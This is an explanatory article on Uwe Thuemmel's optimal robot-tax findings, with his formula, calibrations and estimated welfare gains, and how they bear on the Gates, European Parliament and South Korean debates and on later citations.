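# Uwe Thuemmel's robot-tax findings in the policy debate, and what they imply for AI

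## What did Thuemmel find about taxing robots?

A robot tax is a tax on the machines that firms use in place of workers. Supporters, including Bill Gates, have proposed it to slow automation and to make up for the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. Uwe Thuemmel (also spelt Thümmel) is an economist who took his doctorate at Erasmus University Rotterdam and moved to the University of Zurich. Between 2017 and 2023 he produced several versions of a study of whether a government that already taxes income should also tax robots.

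Thuemmel finds that the United States could benefit from taxing robots, but would gain almost nothing. In his 2018 working paper, the best possible robot tax is worth between $9 and $21 per person per year, and both the tax and the gain shrink as robots get cheaper. In the 2023 journal article, the tax follows a different path, starting as a subsidy, but the gain from taxing or subsidizing robots separately is still close to zero.

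### Why the income tax might need help

An income tax seems like the right tool for reducing inequality caused by robots. It can take more from people who gain from automation and give more to people who lose, while leaving firms free to use whatever machines make them most productive. Leaving firms this freedom follows the principle of production efficiency, which holds that taxes should not alter firms' choice of inputs. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that a government should respect this principle even when it wants to redistribute, provided it can tax every input and output at a separate rate.

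That proviso leaves room for a robot tax. Because there are several kinds of labour, the theorem would require a separate income tax for each, whereas real income taxes depend on what people earn, whatever their job. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Thuemmel (2018) asked whether a tax on robots could stand in for the missing occupational taxes. He defines a robot tax as a proportional tax on the value of the robots a firm buys. The rate can be negative, which makes it a subsidy.

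Thuemmel's simplest model has three groups of workers. Cognitive non-routine workers (managers, professionals, technicians) earn the most. Routine workers, such as clerks, sales staff and machine operators, follow set procedures and earn wages in the middle. Manual non-routine workers, such as cleaners and carers, earn the least, though their work is hard to automate. Robots replace routine labour and complement the other two groups, so each extra robot raises wages at the top and bottom relative to wages in the middle.

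If the government taxes robots, firms buy fewer of them and want more routine workers, so the routine wage rises relative to the cognitive wage. This narrowing of wage gaps, or wage compression, looks like a benefit in itself, but Thuemmel's argument also depends on the income tax.

If an engineer earns $50 an hour and a clerk earns $25, the engineer can match the clerk's income, and pay the same tax, by working half the clerk's hours. This option becomes more attractive as the government takes more from high incomes. People work less when the state takes a larger share of any extra earnings, and this income-tax distortion limits how far the government can redistribute. If the clerk's wage rises to $30, the engineer has to work three-fifths of the clerk's hours to match the clerk's income, and so gains less leisure by cutting back. The government can then redistribute more before high earners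 reduce their hours. On this account, a robot tax is useful because it makes the income tax work better, not because it raises money. Thuemmel notes that adding a revenue target to the model leaves the analysis unchanged.

A robot tax that raises routine wages relative to cognitive wages also raises them relative to manual wages, which creates a problem at the bottom of the wage scale. Routine workers can then more easily match a manual worker's income in fewer hours, which makes the income tax less effective at helping the people who earn least. Whether the government should tax or subsidise robots depends on whether the effect at the top or the bottom of the wage scale matters more, which can't be determined from theory alone.

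### The formula and an example

Proposition 1 of the 2018 working paper puts the two effects on one line:

τqB = ε(C/R) · I(CR) − ε(M/R) · I(RM)

The letters C, R and M stand for cognitive, routine and manual workers. On the left, τ is the tax rate, q the cost of producing a robot and B the number of robots, so τqB is the revenue from the tax. On the right, ε(C/R) is the percentage by which the cognitive wage rises relative to the routine wage when the number of robots rises by 1%, and ε(M/R) is the same thing for the manual wage. Each elasticity multiplies an "incentive effect", which measures how much a change in that wage gap matters for welfare through the income tax:

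I(CR) = f(C) · [1 − ψ(C)] · [ℓ(R) · w(R)/w(C)]^(1 + 1/e)

I(RM) = f(M) · [ψ(M) − 1] · [ℓ(M) · w(M)/w(R)]^(1 + 1/e)

Here:

- f is a group's share of the population.
- ψ is its welfare weight, the value the government places on an extra dollar for a member of that group. The weights average one across the population, so a government that favours the poor gives cognitive workers less than one and manual workers more.
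- w is the group's wage and ℓ the amount of labour each member supplies.
- e is the labour-supply elasticity, the percentage by which people work more when their take-home wage rises by 1%.

The last bracket in I(CR) is the amount of work a cognitive worker would need to do to match a routine worker's income, as with the engineer and the clerk. The last bracket in I(RM) is the amount a routine worker would need to do to match a manual worker's income.

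An example shows how easily the sign can change. The elasticities come from Thuemmel's calibration, and the other figures are illustrative round numbers. Manual workers make up 10% of the population, routine workers 60% and cognitive workers 30%. Their wages are 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and everyone supplies one unit of labour. The labour-supply elasticity is 0.3, which makes the exponent 4.33. The wage elasticities are 0.17 for cognitive relative to routine workers and 0.15 for manual relative to routine workers. The government gives cognitive workers a weight of 0.8.

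The cognitive term is then 0.17 × 0.3 × 0.2 × (1/1.5)^4.33, or about 0.00176. If manual workers have a weight of 1.2, the manual term is 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8^4.33, or about 0.00114. The difference is roughly +0.0006, so the government should tax robots. If the weight on manual workers rises to 1.4, their term doubles to 0.00228 and the difference becomes about −0.0005, which calls for a subsidy. (The weight on routine workers falls from 1.07 to 1.03 to keep the average at one.) The tax becomes a subsidy because the government cares somewhat more about the poorest tenth, with the robots and the labour market unchanged.

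The tax rate is the right-hand side divided by the value of the robots. If the robots in the example were worth 0.03, the +0.0006 would mean a tax of about 2%.

The formula also shows when robots should not be taxed. If robots raised all three wages in the same proportion, both wage elasticities would be zero and so would the tax. The tax would also be zero if income taxes did not affect how hard people work, because there would be no distortion to relieve. And if the government could set a separate income tax for each occupation, it would have no reason to tax robots, and production efficiency would hold again.

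### The 2018 numbers

To calculate a tax rate, Thuemmel built a fuller model in which people differ in how good they would be at each of the three kinds of work and choose the one that pays them best. The wage ranges of the three occupations overlap, as they do in reality. He fitted the model to American wages and employment in 1993, the first year of the robot data. Routine workers then made up 59% of his sample and earned an average of $16.91 an hour in 2016 dollars, compared with $25.36 for cognitive workers and $11.89 for manual workers. His estimate of how robots affect wages relies on Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2017 study of American local labour markets, which covers industrial robots. His numbers are therefore about factory machinery, even though the theory allows a much wider definition of robots.

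He also had to decide how much the government cares about equality, and chose a level that produces average marginal income tax rates of about 27%, close to the actual 28%.

With workers fixed in their occupations, the optimal robot tax is 1.8%. Its welfare gain, expressed as extra consumption, is 0.04% of GDP, or $21.14 per person per year. When workers can change occupation, the optimal tax drops to 0.86% and the gain to $9.22. Switching makes the tax less effective because higher routine wages attract workers from other occupations, who push those wages back down. Thuemmel suggests reading the fixed-occupation case as the short run and the switching case as the medium run. The evidence on switching is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no sign of it in the United States, while Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that many German workers changed occupation and stayed with the same employer.

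Both gains are improvements on the best income tax the government in the model can set without a robot tax. When the government adds a robot tax, it also adjusts the income tax, raising marginal rates slightly on low and middle incomes and lowering them slightly on high ones.

Thümmel's conclusion hardly changed between early versions of his work. In a seminar abstract, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2017), he described the optimal tax as "small and positive", and in his doctoral thesis, *Of Machines and Men* (2019), he called its welfare impact negligible. He sees the small welfare gain as the tax's weakness, but objects to calling the rate itself small. In his contribution to *The Taxation of Robots* (2019), a Barcelona Economics Institute report by Durán-Cabré, Daubanes and colleagues, he points out that the tax falls on the whole value of the robots, so its rate should be compared with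 those of wealth taxes, which are often below 1%, rather than income taxes.

#### What happens as robots get cheaper

In the 2018 simulations, the case for a robot tax mostly weakens as robots spread, even though inequality rises. Thuemmel lowered the price of robots step by step, by up to 40%, and recomputed the best policy each time. When workers can switch occupations, the tax and its welfare gain fall throughout, to nearly zero. When they can't, the tax first rises slightly and the gain climbs to about $23, and then both decline.

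The tax rate falls partly because firms' purchases of robots grow much faster than the price falls. The number of robots per thousand workers rises from below 1 to more than 50, so the value of the stock rises more than thirtyfold despite the lower price. The formula fixes the revenue that the tax should raise, so a more valuable stock means a lower rate. In the example above, doubling the value of the robots from 0.03 to 0.06 would halve the tax from 2% to 1%.

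That explanation is incomplete, because the optimal revenue also changes. It rises at first and then falls, so the welfare effects on the right-hand side of the formula eventually weaken too. When workers can switch occupations, these effects weaken because routine workers leave for other occupations until almost none remain, and a tax meant to raise routine wages then helps few people. The tax never quite reaches zero, because robots still affect manual and cognitive wages differently.

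#### Why the gains are an upper bound

Thuemmel regards his estimated welfare gains as an upper bound because his model differs from the data in two ways that both make the tax look more beneficial. Between 1993 and 2005, the quality-adjusted price of robots fell by about 60% while the number in use roughly tripled, which implies a price elasticity of robot adoption of 3.33. In the model it is 18.41, so firms react to price more than five times as strongly as they seem to have done. A tax changes wages only by changing how many robots firms buy, so a model in which firms overreact to price overstates the tax's effect. The model also exaggerates how much robots widen wage gaps, so the tax has more inequality to reduce. Thuemmel could not correct one error without making the other worse.

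This argument is informal, and it bounds the gain from a robot tax but not the optimal rate. That rate would be lower if prices reacted more strongly and higher if inequality were greater, so 1.8% could be too high or too low. The bound also depends on having a well-designed income tax. In the 2019 Barcelona report, Thuemmel wrote that income taxes need to become more progressive as robots spread, and that if this is politically impossible, the case for a robot tax "will have to be revisited". Other omitted factors weaken the case for the tax, since officials would have to decide which machines count as robots and firms could move production abroad.

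### The 2023 revision

The published version of *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023) has the same title and basic mechanism as the 2018 paper, but its larger model includes other kinds of capital besides robots. In this model, it is best to subsidise robots while they are expensive and to tax them as they get cheaper. The 2018 paper instead had a positive tax from the start, which fell towards zero.

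The journal restricts the full text to subscribers, and the abstract contains no rates, dollar amounts or explanation of what reversed the path. The 2018 formula shows that a subsidy is the right policy whenever a robot tax does more harm at the bottom of the wage scale than good at the top. Small changes to a model can change which effect is larger, as a single welfare weight did in the worked example. This is a reason to put little trust in any particular path for the tax, including the newer one.

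The conclusion about welfare is stronger in the revised article than in the 2018 version. The 2018 gains assumed an ideal income tax, and a sceptic could reply that no country has one. In the article, Thuemmel instead considers a reform of the existing tax system. He finds that most of the available gain comes from adjusting the income tax, and that the additional gains from taxing robots differently from other equipment capital (machines and similar business assets, but not buildings) are "close to zero". That figure covers only the gain from treating robots as a special case, so taxing equipment in general may still have some benefit.

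### Why other estimates are higher

Other economists using the same logic have reached quite different rates. By Thuemmel's account, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of MIT put the optimal robot tax at 2.7% in the 2018 version of their study. In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) put it at up to 10% with a fully flexible income tax, and up to 30% with a simpler income tax and a lump-sum rebate. In 2014, Ctirad Slavík and Hakan Yazici estimated an optimal tax of almost 40% on equipment capital as a whole.

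The highest figure, 40%, is larger partly because Slavík and Yazici's tax falls on the yearly return from equipment, while the others fall on the value of the robots. If a machine worth $100 earns its owner $5 a year, an annual tax of 2% on its value takes $2, which is 40% of the return. Real returns vary, and the two taxes cover different machines, but much of the difference between 1.8% and 40% may come from how the taxes are measured.

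A deeper difference is which workers the models include. Guerreiro and colleagues have only two groups, routine and non-routine, and no low-paid manual workers below the routine ones. A robot tax in their model narrows the only wage gap, so there is no opposing effect to lower the rate and a subsidy never makes sense. Slavík and Yazici also leave out the squeeze on middle wages. Thuemmel includes manual workers as a third group, so in his model either a tax or a subsidy can be optimal. Since routine workers do earn more than manual ones on average, this seems a clear point in his favour. He also describes the 2017 simulations of Guerreiro and colleagues as mostly illustrative, because routine and non-routine workers start out equal in number and pay, which is far from the American labour market he matched. The 10% and 30% figures are the peaks that the tax reaches as automation proceeds,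 while his 1.8% is the rate at the initial robot price.

Slavík and Yazici found large welfare gains as well as a high tax rate. They started from the existing American tax system, which left much to improve, while the government in Thuemmel's 2018 paper had already optimized its income tax. His 2023 paper also starts from the existing system, and it attributes most of the gains to the income tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) extends Slavík and Yazici's model to AI.

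Costinot and Werning's estimate is the closest to Thuemmel's. They derived a formula that needs only a few measurable quantities, such as the effect of robots on wages and the current marginal tax rates, instead of building a complete model economy. But the formula assumes that existing policy is already optimal. Thuemmel later quoted their rate as 1% in the Barcelona report, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the order of magnitude is not in dispute. Dizikes (2022) reported in the MIT News article *Should we tax robots?* that Costinot summed up the result by saying such taxes should be "pretty small".

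The remaining disagreement comes from the time period each paper considers. The final version of *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) concludes that a government should tax robots only while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still in the labour force. Once they retire, the best rate is zero. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) considers only the long run and also finds a best rate of zero, but for a different reason. The tax discourages investment, and over time the harm from that outweighs the benefit of redistribution. Thuemmel's 2018 model has a single period, so it omits this slow loss of capital, which is one more reason to think its estimate of $9 to $21 is on the high side.

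## Does the finding answer Gates, the European Parliament and South Korea?

The three best-known robot-tax debates came before Thuemmel's 2018 working paper. A committee of the European Parliament produced a draft report on robots in May 2016, and the full Parliament voted in February 2017. Gates made his proposal the same month, and South Korea moved to reduce its tax breaks for automation in August. Thuemmel took his question from these debates. He cites the Parliament's draft and Gates on his opening page, asks whether a robot tax is a good idea, and concludes that he has found no strong case for one.

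Thuemmel's finding addresses one argument for a robot tax, that it narrows wage gaps and so helps the income tax redistribute. Gates and the Parliament's committee relied mostly on other arguments, and South Korea did not introduce a robot tax.

### Gates's 2017 proposal

In *Bill Gates: This is why we should tax robots*, an interview with the news site Quartz (Delaney 2017), Gates argued that if a factory worker pays income tax and social security tax on $50,000 worth of work, the government should tax a robot doing the same work "at a similar level". He wanted to spend the revenue on work that people do better than machines, such as looking after the elderly and teaching smaller classes. He was also willing to slow automation somewhat, because he expected machines to take over warehouse work, driving and cleaning at about the same time, and thought the worst-hit communities would need time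 to adjust.

Thuemmel's result addresses only part of the revenue argument. In his model, needing more money is not a reason to tax robots, because the government can already raise it through the income tax. Gates also said he liked taxation because it separates raising money from deciding how to use it. If it does, any tax could pay for carers and teachers, and there would have to be another reason to choose a robot tax. But Gates was worried about people who lose their jobs and stop paying income tax. Thuemmel's workers can always find work at some wage, so his model can't show how much revenue would be lost through unemployment.

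Gates and Thuemmel also have very different rates in mind. At the average effective US tax on labour of 25.5%, which covers more than the taxes Gates listed, $50,000 of work yields $12,750 a year in tax. If the robot that replaces the worker costs $100,000 (a round number for illustration), Thuemmel's highest 2018 rate of 1.8% yields $1,800. A tax at Gates's "similar level" would therefore be several times what Thuemmel considers best. The small welfare gain Thuemmel finds can't be used to predict the effect of such a tax, which could easily be a welfare loss.

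Thuemmel's tax would not slow automation much either. If robot adoption responds to the tax as he found it responded to falling prices from 1993 to 2005, a 1.8% tax would reduce the number of robots by about 6% at most. His model also has a single period, so it can't show whether a delay would give workers and towns useful time to adjust. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a robot tax is worthwhile only until today's routine workers retire, which gives some support to slowing automation temporarily.

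#### Summers's objection

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied to Gates within weeks. In *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, Summers (2017) asked readers to imagine that 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop anyone from building them. He preferred to let society have the extra output and use taxes and transfers to protect the displaced workers. He called Gates's tax "protectionism against progress".

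Summers's argument restates the production-efficiency principle. He treats producing income and distributing it as separate steps, which leaves out the income-tax distortion that a robot tax can reduce. If Thuemmel's model is right, Summers is wrong in principle, but his practical advice is still nearly right, because the gain from departing from it never exceeds $25 per person per year in the 2018 simulations.

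Summers also saw no reason to single out robots when check-in kiosks, word processors and mobile banking save labour too. He doubted that tax authorities could tell labour-saving machines from those that make workers more productive. Thuemmel's 2023 article found that taxing robots differently from other equipment brings almost no benefit, which supports Summers's objection to singling them out.

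Summers also argued that innovators keep only a small part of the benefit from what they invent, so there is as much reason to subsidise new technology as to tax it. In Thuemmel's model, robots have a given price and nobody invents better ones. Including innovation would probably lower the best tax rate further.

### Gates's 2026 proposal

Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 in an essay on AI. In a shortened version published as *Guest essay*, he proposed taxing robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for the use of their models. Representative Greg Casar of Texas had proposed a token-tax bill earlier that month, according to a New York Times extract on TaxProf Blog.

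Gates still makes the revenue argument, now in a sharper form. In the passage reproduced in Going Concern's *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax*, he argues that displaced workers will pay less income tax just when they most need retraining and benefits. Some of his critics accept this, including one who wrote in GeekWire that his prescription was mostly wrong but agreed that AI erodes the wages whose taxes pay for the safety net.

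Gates now also argues that the tax system nudges firms towards machines, because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot from taxable profit straight away. But firms deduct wages straight away too, so an immediate write-off treats machines and wages alike under the profit tax, and the bias comes from the payroll tax. The remedy could therefore be a lower tax on workers instead of a new one on machines. Economists suggested this in 2017, arguing that payroll taxes fall hardest on low earners and that cutting them would make those workers cheaper to employ. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2017) included the suggestion in a round-up of replies to Gates.

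Gates thinks economists who call his tax inefficient overlook "the broader value of work for individuals and society", Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. He expects AI to make countries rich enough to accept a little inefficiency to keep people employed.

Thuemmel's calculations can't refute this, because the people in his model value what they can buy and dislike working, so a job is worth only its pay to them. If work also brings dignity and company, or keeps a town together, then a tax that preserves jobs has a benefit that his $9 to $21 omits. Including it would require estimates of how many jobs the tax saves and what each is worth beyond the wage, and Gates gives neither.

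One of Gates's examples suggests that the inefficiency might not be small. He worries about a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. A tax that added 1.8% to the robot's cost would raise it to $10.18, and the firm would still replace the worker. Saving that job would take a tax of about 100%. A modest tax preserves only the jobs that machines do for nearly the same cost as people. Gates may see this limit, because he also proposes a "Human Reserved" category of work that machines may not take over. In 2017 he had preferred taxes to bans.

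### What the European Parliament rejected

The European Parliament rejected a proposal to examine a robot tax, but it never voted on a detailed plan for one. The text of the proposal had already changed considerably before the vote.

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote the first version for the Legal Affairs Committee. In her *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, Delvaux (2016) proposed considering whether companies should have to report how much robots and AI contribute to their results, "for the purpose of taxation and social security contributions". Fox Business reported that firms would also have had to declare what they saved in social security contributions by using robots in place of staff. Delvaux did not propose a tax, but she feared for the funding of social security if the basis of taxation stayed the same, and she invited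 member states to consider a basic income.

A tax appeared in the version that the committee sent to the full Parliament in January 2017, the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017). The committee wanted the European Union to examine a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining one, to fund support and retraining for workers who had lost their jobs. It also called for a debate on whether tax and social systems were sustainable, including the possible introduction of a basic income. The report's paragraph on social security no longer mentioned company reporting.

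On 16 February 2017 the Parliament also removed the tax, voting it down by 302 to 288 with 22 abstentions, according to Basic Income News (2017). It would have survived if eight members had changed sides. Members rejected the wording on basic income by 328 to 286. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), omits the whole recital on taxing robots and the sentence about tax systems and basic income. The paragraph on social security now ends with a request that the European Commission analyse how automation might affect it.

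The remaining text dealt mostly with ethics and legal liability, and it was only a recommendation. The Commission could decline to act on it if it gave reasons (Insurance Journal, 2017). Delvaux blamed what she called a right-wing coalition of liberals and conservatives for refusing to consider possible job losses (EU Reporter, 2017). The International Federation of Robotics welcomed the result and argued that a tax would have held back innovation and competitiveness (New Atlas).

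In a footnote, Thuemmel quotes the 2016 draft's passage on company reporting as an example of policy makers suggesting a robot tax. That overstates what the passage proposed, and the committee had replaced the passage well before his paper appeared. His finding is not an argument against company reporting. Better records of where firms use robots could help improve his estimates, since his model greatly exaggerates how strongly firms respond to robot prices.

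His result is more relevant to the committee's plan to spend the proceeds on retraining. In his 2018 model, a robot tax is worth less than half as much when workers can change occupation. Successful retraining would make such changes easier, which would weaken the wage argument for the tax that funds it. But workers in the model switch without paying for courses, so Thuemmel does not test whether retraining is worth its cost or whether robot owners should pay for it.

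The Parliament and Thuemmel may be referring to different machines. The resolution proposes defining a smart robot as one that gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings and has at least a minor physical form. A welding arm that repeats a fixed program might not meet that definition, but Thuemmel's estimates rely on industrial-robot data that includes such machines. Software agents would fall outside both the resolution's definition and the data.

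### South Korea's smaller tax break

In August 2017 the government of South Korean President Moon Jae-in moved to reduce tax breaks for companies that invested in automation. This is often called the world's first robot tax, although firms would not owe a new tax on the robots they bought. According to an article by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, written the year after Gates's interview, no country had yet introduced a robot tax.

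Cutting a tax credit for robots differs in substance from imposing Thuemmel's tax, because he measures the tax from what a robot costs to produce (the undistorted price). Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and the government gives buyers a 10% tax credit, so a firm pays $90,000 after tax. (These figures are illustrative, not the Korean rates.) If the government cuts the credit to 8%, the firm pays $92,000. In Thuemmel's terms, the tax rate has risen from −10% to −8%, and robots still receive a subsidy. Under his 1.8% tax, the firm would pay $101,800.

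The 2018 paper's results would support such a cut if the same rates suited Korea, since it moves the price in the right direction. The $9 to $21 measures the gain from moving from no tax to the best tax, so it is not an estimate of what the cut is worth. As a rule of thumb, the harm from a badly set tax grows with the square of the error. Moving from no tax to the best rate of 1.8% removes an error of 1.8 points, and 1.8² is about 3.2. Cutting a subsidy from 10% to 8% shrinks the error from 11.8 points to 9.8, and 11.8² − 9.8² is 43.2. By this rough measure, trimming the subsidy would be worth about thirteen times as much as introducing the tax. A government could reasonably conclude that a robot tax is not worth the trouble and still gain a good deal by cutting a subsidy.

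That case could be weaker in practice because a credit may only offset other taxes on the profits a robot earns, leaving no subsidy overall. The best policy in Thuemmel's 2023 article also moves from a subsidy to a tax as robots get cheaper. A government following that policy would start with a tax break and shrink it as prices fall, which is roughly what South Korea did. But Thuemmel fitted his 2018 model to American workers, and the right moment to switch could be quite different in Korea.

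### How the United States taxes workers and machines

The starting point matters in the United States too, where labour bears much more tax than machinery. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that labour bears an effective tax of 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the benefits that people lose when they earn more. They put the tax on software and equipment at only 5%, down from about 20% in 2000 (MIT Stone Center, 2026, *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI*). Roughly half of that fall came from more generous write-offs. Congress let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year from 2017, allowed this to start phasing out after 2023, and made it permanent in 2025.

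A rough conversion makes these figures comparable with Thuemmel's. If a machine worth $100 earns $5 a year, a 5% tax on that return is 25 cents, or 0.25% of the machine's value. The 20% tax of 2000 would have been $1, or 1%. If Thuemmel's best rates of 0.86% and 1.8% are read as annual taxes, the United States in 2000 was already taxing equipment slightly more heavily than the lower rate, without a robot tax. Restoring the old treatment would get much the same result without anyone having to decide what counts as a robot. The conversion depends on the assumed return, and it applies a tax that Thuemmel meant for robots to all equipment.

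Thuemmel's model already includes the imbalance that Gates objects to in 2026. Its workers face marginal income tax rates of about 27% while its robots go untaxed, yet the best robot tax is still only 1.8%. The gap between 25.5% and 5% therefore does not justify the equal rates that Gates proposed in 2017. A tax on labour funds redistribution, but a tax on robots also makes production less efficient, so equal rates have no special merit.

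Acemoglu and colleagues take a different view of how large the imbalance between taxes on labour and capital should be. In their model, the rates that make households best off while raising a fixed amount of revenue are 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. Today's taxes, in the same model, keep employment too low and lead firms to automate tasks that people could do just as well. If the government left existing rates alone, they would support an automation tax of 10.15%, under which a firm would replace a worker only if the machine cut the cost of the task by more than 10.15%. They estimate that this tax would raise employment by 1.14%. It would not save the worker's job in Gates's example, because the robot there costs half as much as the worker.

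Their 10.15% automation tax does not contradict Thuemmel's 1.8% robot tax, because it targets tasks where a machine replaces a worker and mainly addresses lost employment, whereas his covers every robot and addresses unequal wages. There can therefore be a case for taxing automation even if his finding is right. But they estimate that cutting taxes on labour would have created jobs at a lower cost. The United States cut taxes on capital between 2000 and the mid-2010s, which cost over $162,000 in revenue for each job created. Using the same revenue to combine lower capital taxes with an automation tax would have cost $67,000 per job, and using it to cut taxes on labour would have cost less than $46,000.

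## How has the finding been reported and cited?

Thuemmel's finding reached the public in January 2019, when he defended his doctoral thesis in Rotterdam and the Dutch press presented the finding as an answer to Gates. Most coverage reported his conclusion correctly but simplified his reasoning. Economists have since cited the study as one of several on robot taxes, but policy documents rarely mention it. The clearest exception is a 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

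### Thuemmel's public case in 2019

The day before the defence, the Tinbergen Institute, the Dutch graduate school where Thuemmel had trained, published an announcement headed "Taxing robots? Not recommended". Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Taxing robots not recommended* (2019) carried almost the same text. According to both, a robot tax can be worthwhile because it narrows wage gaps, but Thuemmel found the welfare gains negligible and so did not recommend it. Neither gave a tax rate or a dollar figure, or mentioned that the best policy might be a subsidy.

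Thuemmel was more precise in *Propositions to accompany the Thesis "Of Machines and Men"*, a list of short statements that he submitted with the thesis. Three of them sum up his results on robots, including the possibility of a subsidy. Others help explain why he studied wages instead of lost jobs. He thought automation would lead to income inequality in the near future, before any mass exit from the labour force. Whether such an exit eventually happened would depend on how fast displaced workers could learn new tasks. He therefore thought it less urgent to worry, as Gates did, about people who stop earning and paying tax.

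The Dutch financial daily FD covered the thesis on 22 January, and the tax-news site Nextens summarised FD's article. Nextens contrasted Thuemmel's position with those of Gates and Benoît Hamon, the French Socialist presidential candidate, who wanted firms to pay social contributions on the value they add and not only on wages. It reported Thuemmel's conclusion accurately, but attributed rising inequality to growing demand for highly educated workers and shrinking demand for everyone else. That description fits the thesis chapters on education better than the chapter on robots, where robots replace workers on middling wages and manual workers earn less. By leaving out the manual workers, Nextens also left out the reason for a possible subsidy.

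In an interview with the Dutch technology magazine De Ingenieur, Thuemmel put the gain from a robot tax at about $20 per person per year. He added that the true gain is probably smaller, since his model doesn't let firms move production abroad. He preferred a more progressive income tax and tougher action against dominant companies, especially in technology and finance, including breaking up the largest.

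Two details in the interview need correcting. The magazine described the $20 as an increase in purchasing power, but people would not each have $20 more to spend, because the figure measures welfare and part of the gain comes from sharing income more equally. De Ingenieur also quoted him as saying that the research proves that regulation, such as splitting up large firms, brings the greatest welfare gains. According to its abstract, Thümmel's thesis contains two studies of education and tax policy and one of robots, none of which deals with competition. His advice on dominant firms may be sound, but it isn't a result of his robot-tax model.

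#### Three tax rates for the same $20

De Ingenieur linked the $20 gain to a tax of 3.5–4% on the purchase of a robot. In the 2018 working paper, Thuemmel paired a gain of $21.14 with a tax of 1.8%. The thesis abstract gives no rate, and the discrepancy is unexplained. Thuemmel may have used a different calibration in the thesis, or he may have converted a yearly tax into a single payment, though he mentioned no such conversion in the interview. For example, a tax of 1% a year on a robot that loses its value evenly over seven years adds up to 4% of the purchase price.

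Later in 2019, in the Barcelona report by Durán-Cabré and colleagues, he gave another combination, a best tax of about 1% and a gain of about $20. In the working paper, the rate is near 1% when workers can change occupation, but the gain is then only $9.22. The $20 gain is for the case where they can't. He seems to have taken the rate from one case and the gain from the other. The gain he quoted in public is the higher of his two main estimates.

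#### Support for redistribution

Thuemmel opposed a robot tax but not redistribution. At the end of an interview with the Dutch economics magazine ESB, which Hitzemann published as *Robottaks heeft weinig effect* ("A robot tax has little effect"), he imagined a machine that could do nearly all work. He said it could produce a wonderful society or a terrible one, depending on how people shared the gains. He thought the distribution of income mattered much more than the number of hours worked.

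In his introduction to the Barcelona report, José María Durán-Cabré cites Thuemmel for the point that a robot tax leads firms to hire more routine workers at higher wages, which reduces inequality. He doesn't mention the $20 figure or Thuemmel's judgement that the case for the tax is "weak", so someone who read only the introduction could think Thuemmel supports the tax.

### Who cites the study

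IDEAS, an online database of economics research, lists about fourteen works that cite Thuemmel's 2018 working paper, counting different versions of a work once. They include Costinot and Werning's study of robot taxes and a 2020 survey of capital taxation by Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström. Others cover less closely related subjects, such as minimum wages, self-driving vehicles and the taxation of Uber. Software compiles the list, so it probably misses some citations.

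Only one work on the list comes from a policy institution, the IMF. *For the Benefit of All* (Berg, Bounader, Gueorguiev and colleagues, 2021) examines how fiscal policy can balance equality against efficiency as automation spreads. It is a working paper, so it does not commit the Fund to its conclusions. Two of its authors, Ryota Nakatani and Hiroaki Miyamoto, later cited Thuemmel's journal article in their own work.

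Nakatani (2022), in *Optimal Fiscal Policy in the Automated Economy*, cited the article before it appeared in print. He reported that either a tax or a subsidy on robots can be best, depending on their price, and that adjusting the income tax achieves most of the welfare gains. Both statements are accurate. But he also wrote that all work in this field, including Thuemmel's, studies only taxes on labour and robots. That was true of Thuemmel's 2018 working paper, but Thuemmel added other kinds of capital in the article Nakatani cited. The mistake matters because the article's comparison between robots and other equipment depends on that addition.

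Nakatani and Miyamoto list the 2023 article among studies on whether and when to tax automation, but attribute no result to it. They then present capital income taxes as their own paper's addition to this literature, again without mentioning the non-robot capital in Thuemmel's model.

The 2026 paper's finding that the best long-run robot tax is zero also calls for some caution. In 2022, Nakatani weighted each group by its share of the population and found that welfare kept rising with the robot tax up to 25%, the highest rate he tried. The 2026 paper also weights groups by population but reaches the opposite answer. Among other changes, it assumes that robots wear out three times as fast and that investors are less patient. Nakatani's 2022 estimates at high tax rates are hard to take literally, since they imply that a 25% tax would cost capitalists more than their entire consumption. Still,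 the reversal suggests that conclusions about robot taxes can depend heavily on a model's assumptions.

### Policy papers that reach similar conclusions

Several well-known papers argue against or question robot taxes without citing Thuemmel. One is *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, and written by its president, Robert Atkinson. None of its 105 notes refers to Thuemmel or to Costinot and Werning.

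Thuemmel and Atkinson both oppose a robot tax, but their reasons differ enough that Thuemmel's study would have been an awkward source for Atkinson. Atkinson denies that automation will increase inequality and argues for larger tax breaks on machinery, partly because firms capture only about half of the social benefit of investing in new equipment. Thuemmel accepts that robots increase inequality and rejects the tax only because it achieves so little.

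An EU-funded policy brief is closer to Thuemmel's view. *Taxing robots?* (Hötte and Theodorakopoulos, 2021) concluded that a robot tax could help to share income more fairly, but that income taxes and existing social transfers may do so better. The brief doesn't cite Thuemmel, but it does cite Bastani and Waldenström's 2020 survey, which cites him. That indirect link isn't enough to show influence, especially as many economists would prefer the income tax on general grounds.

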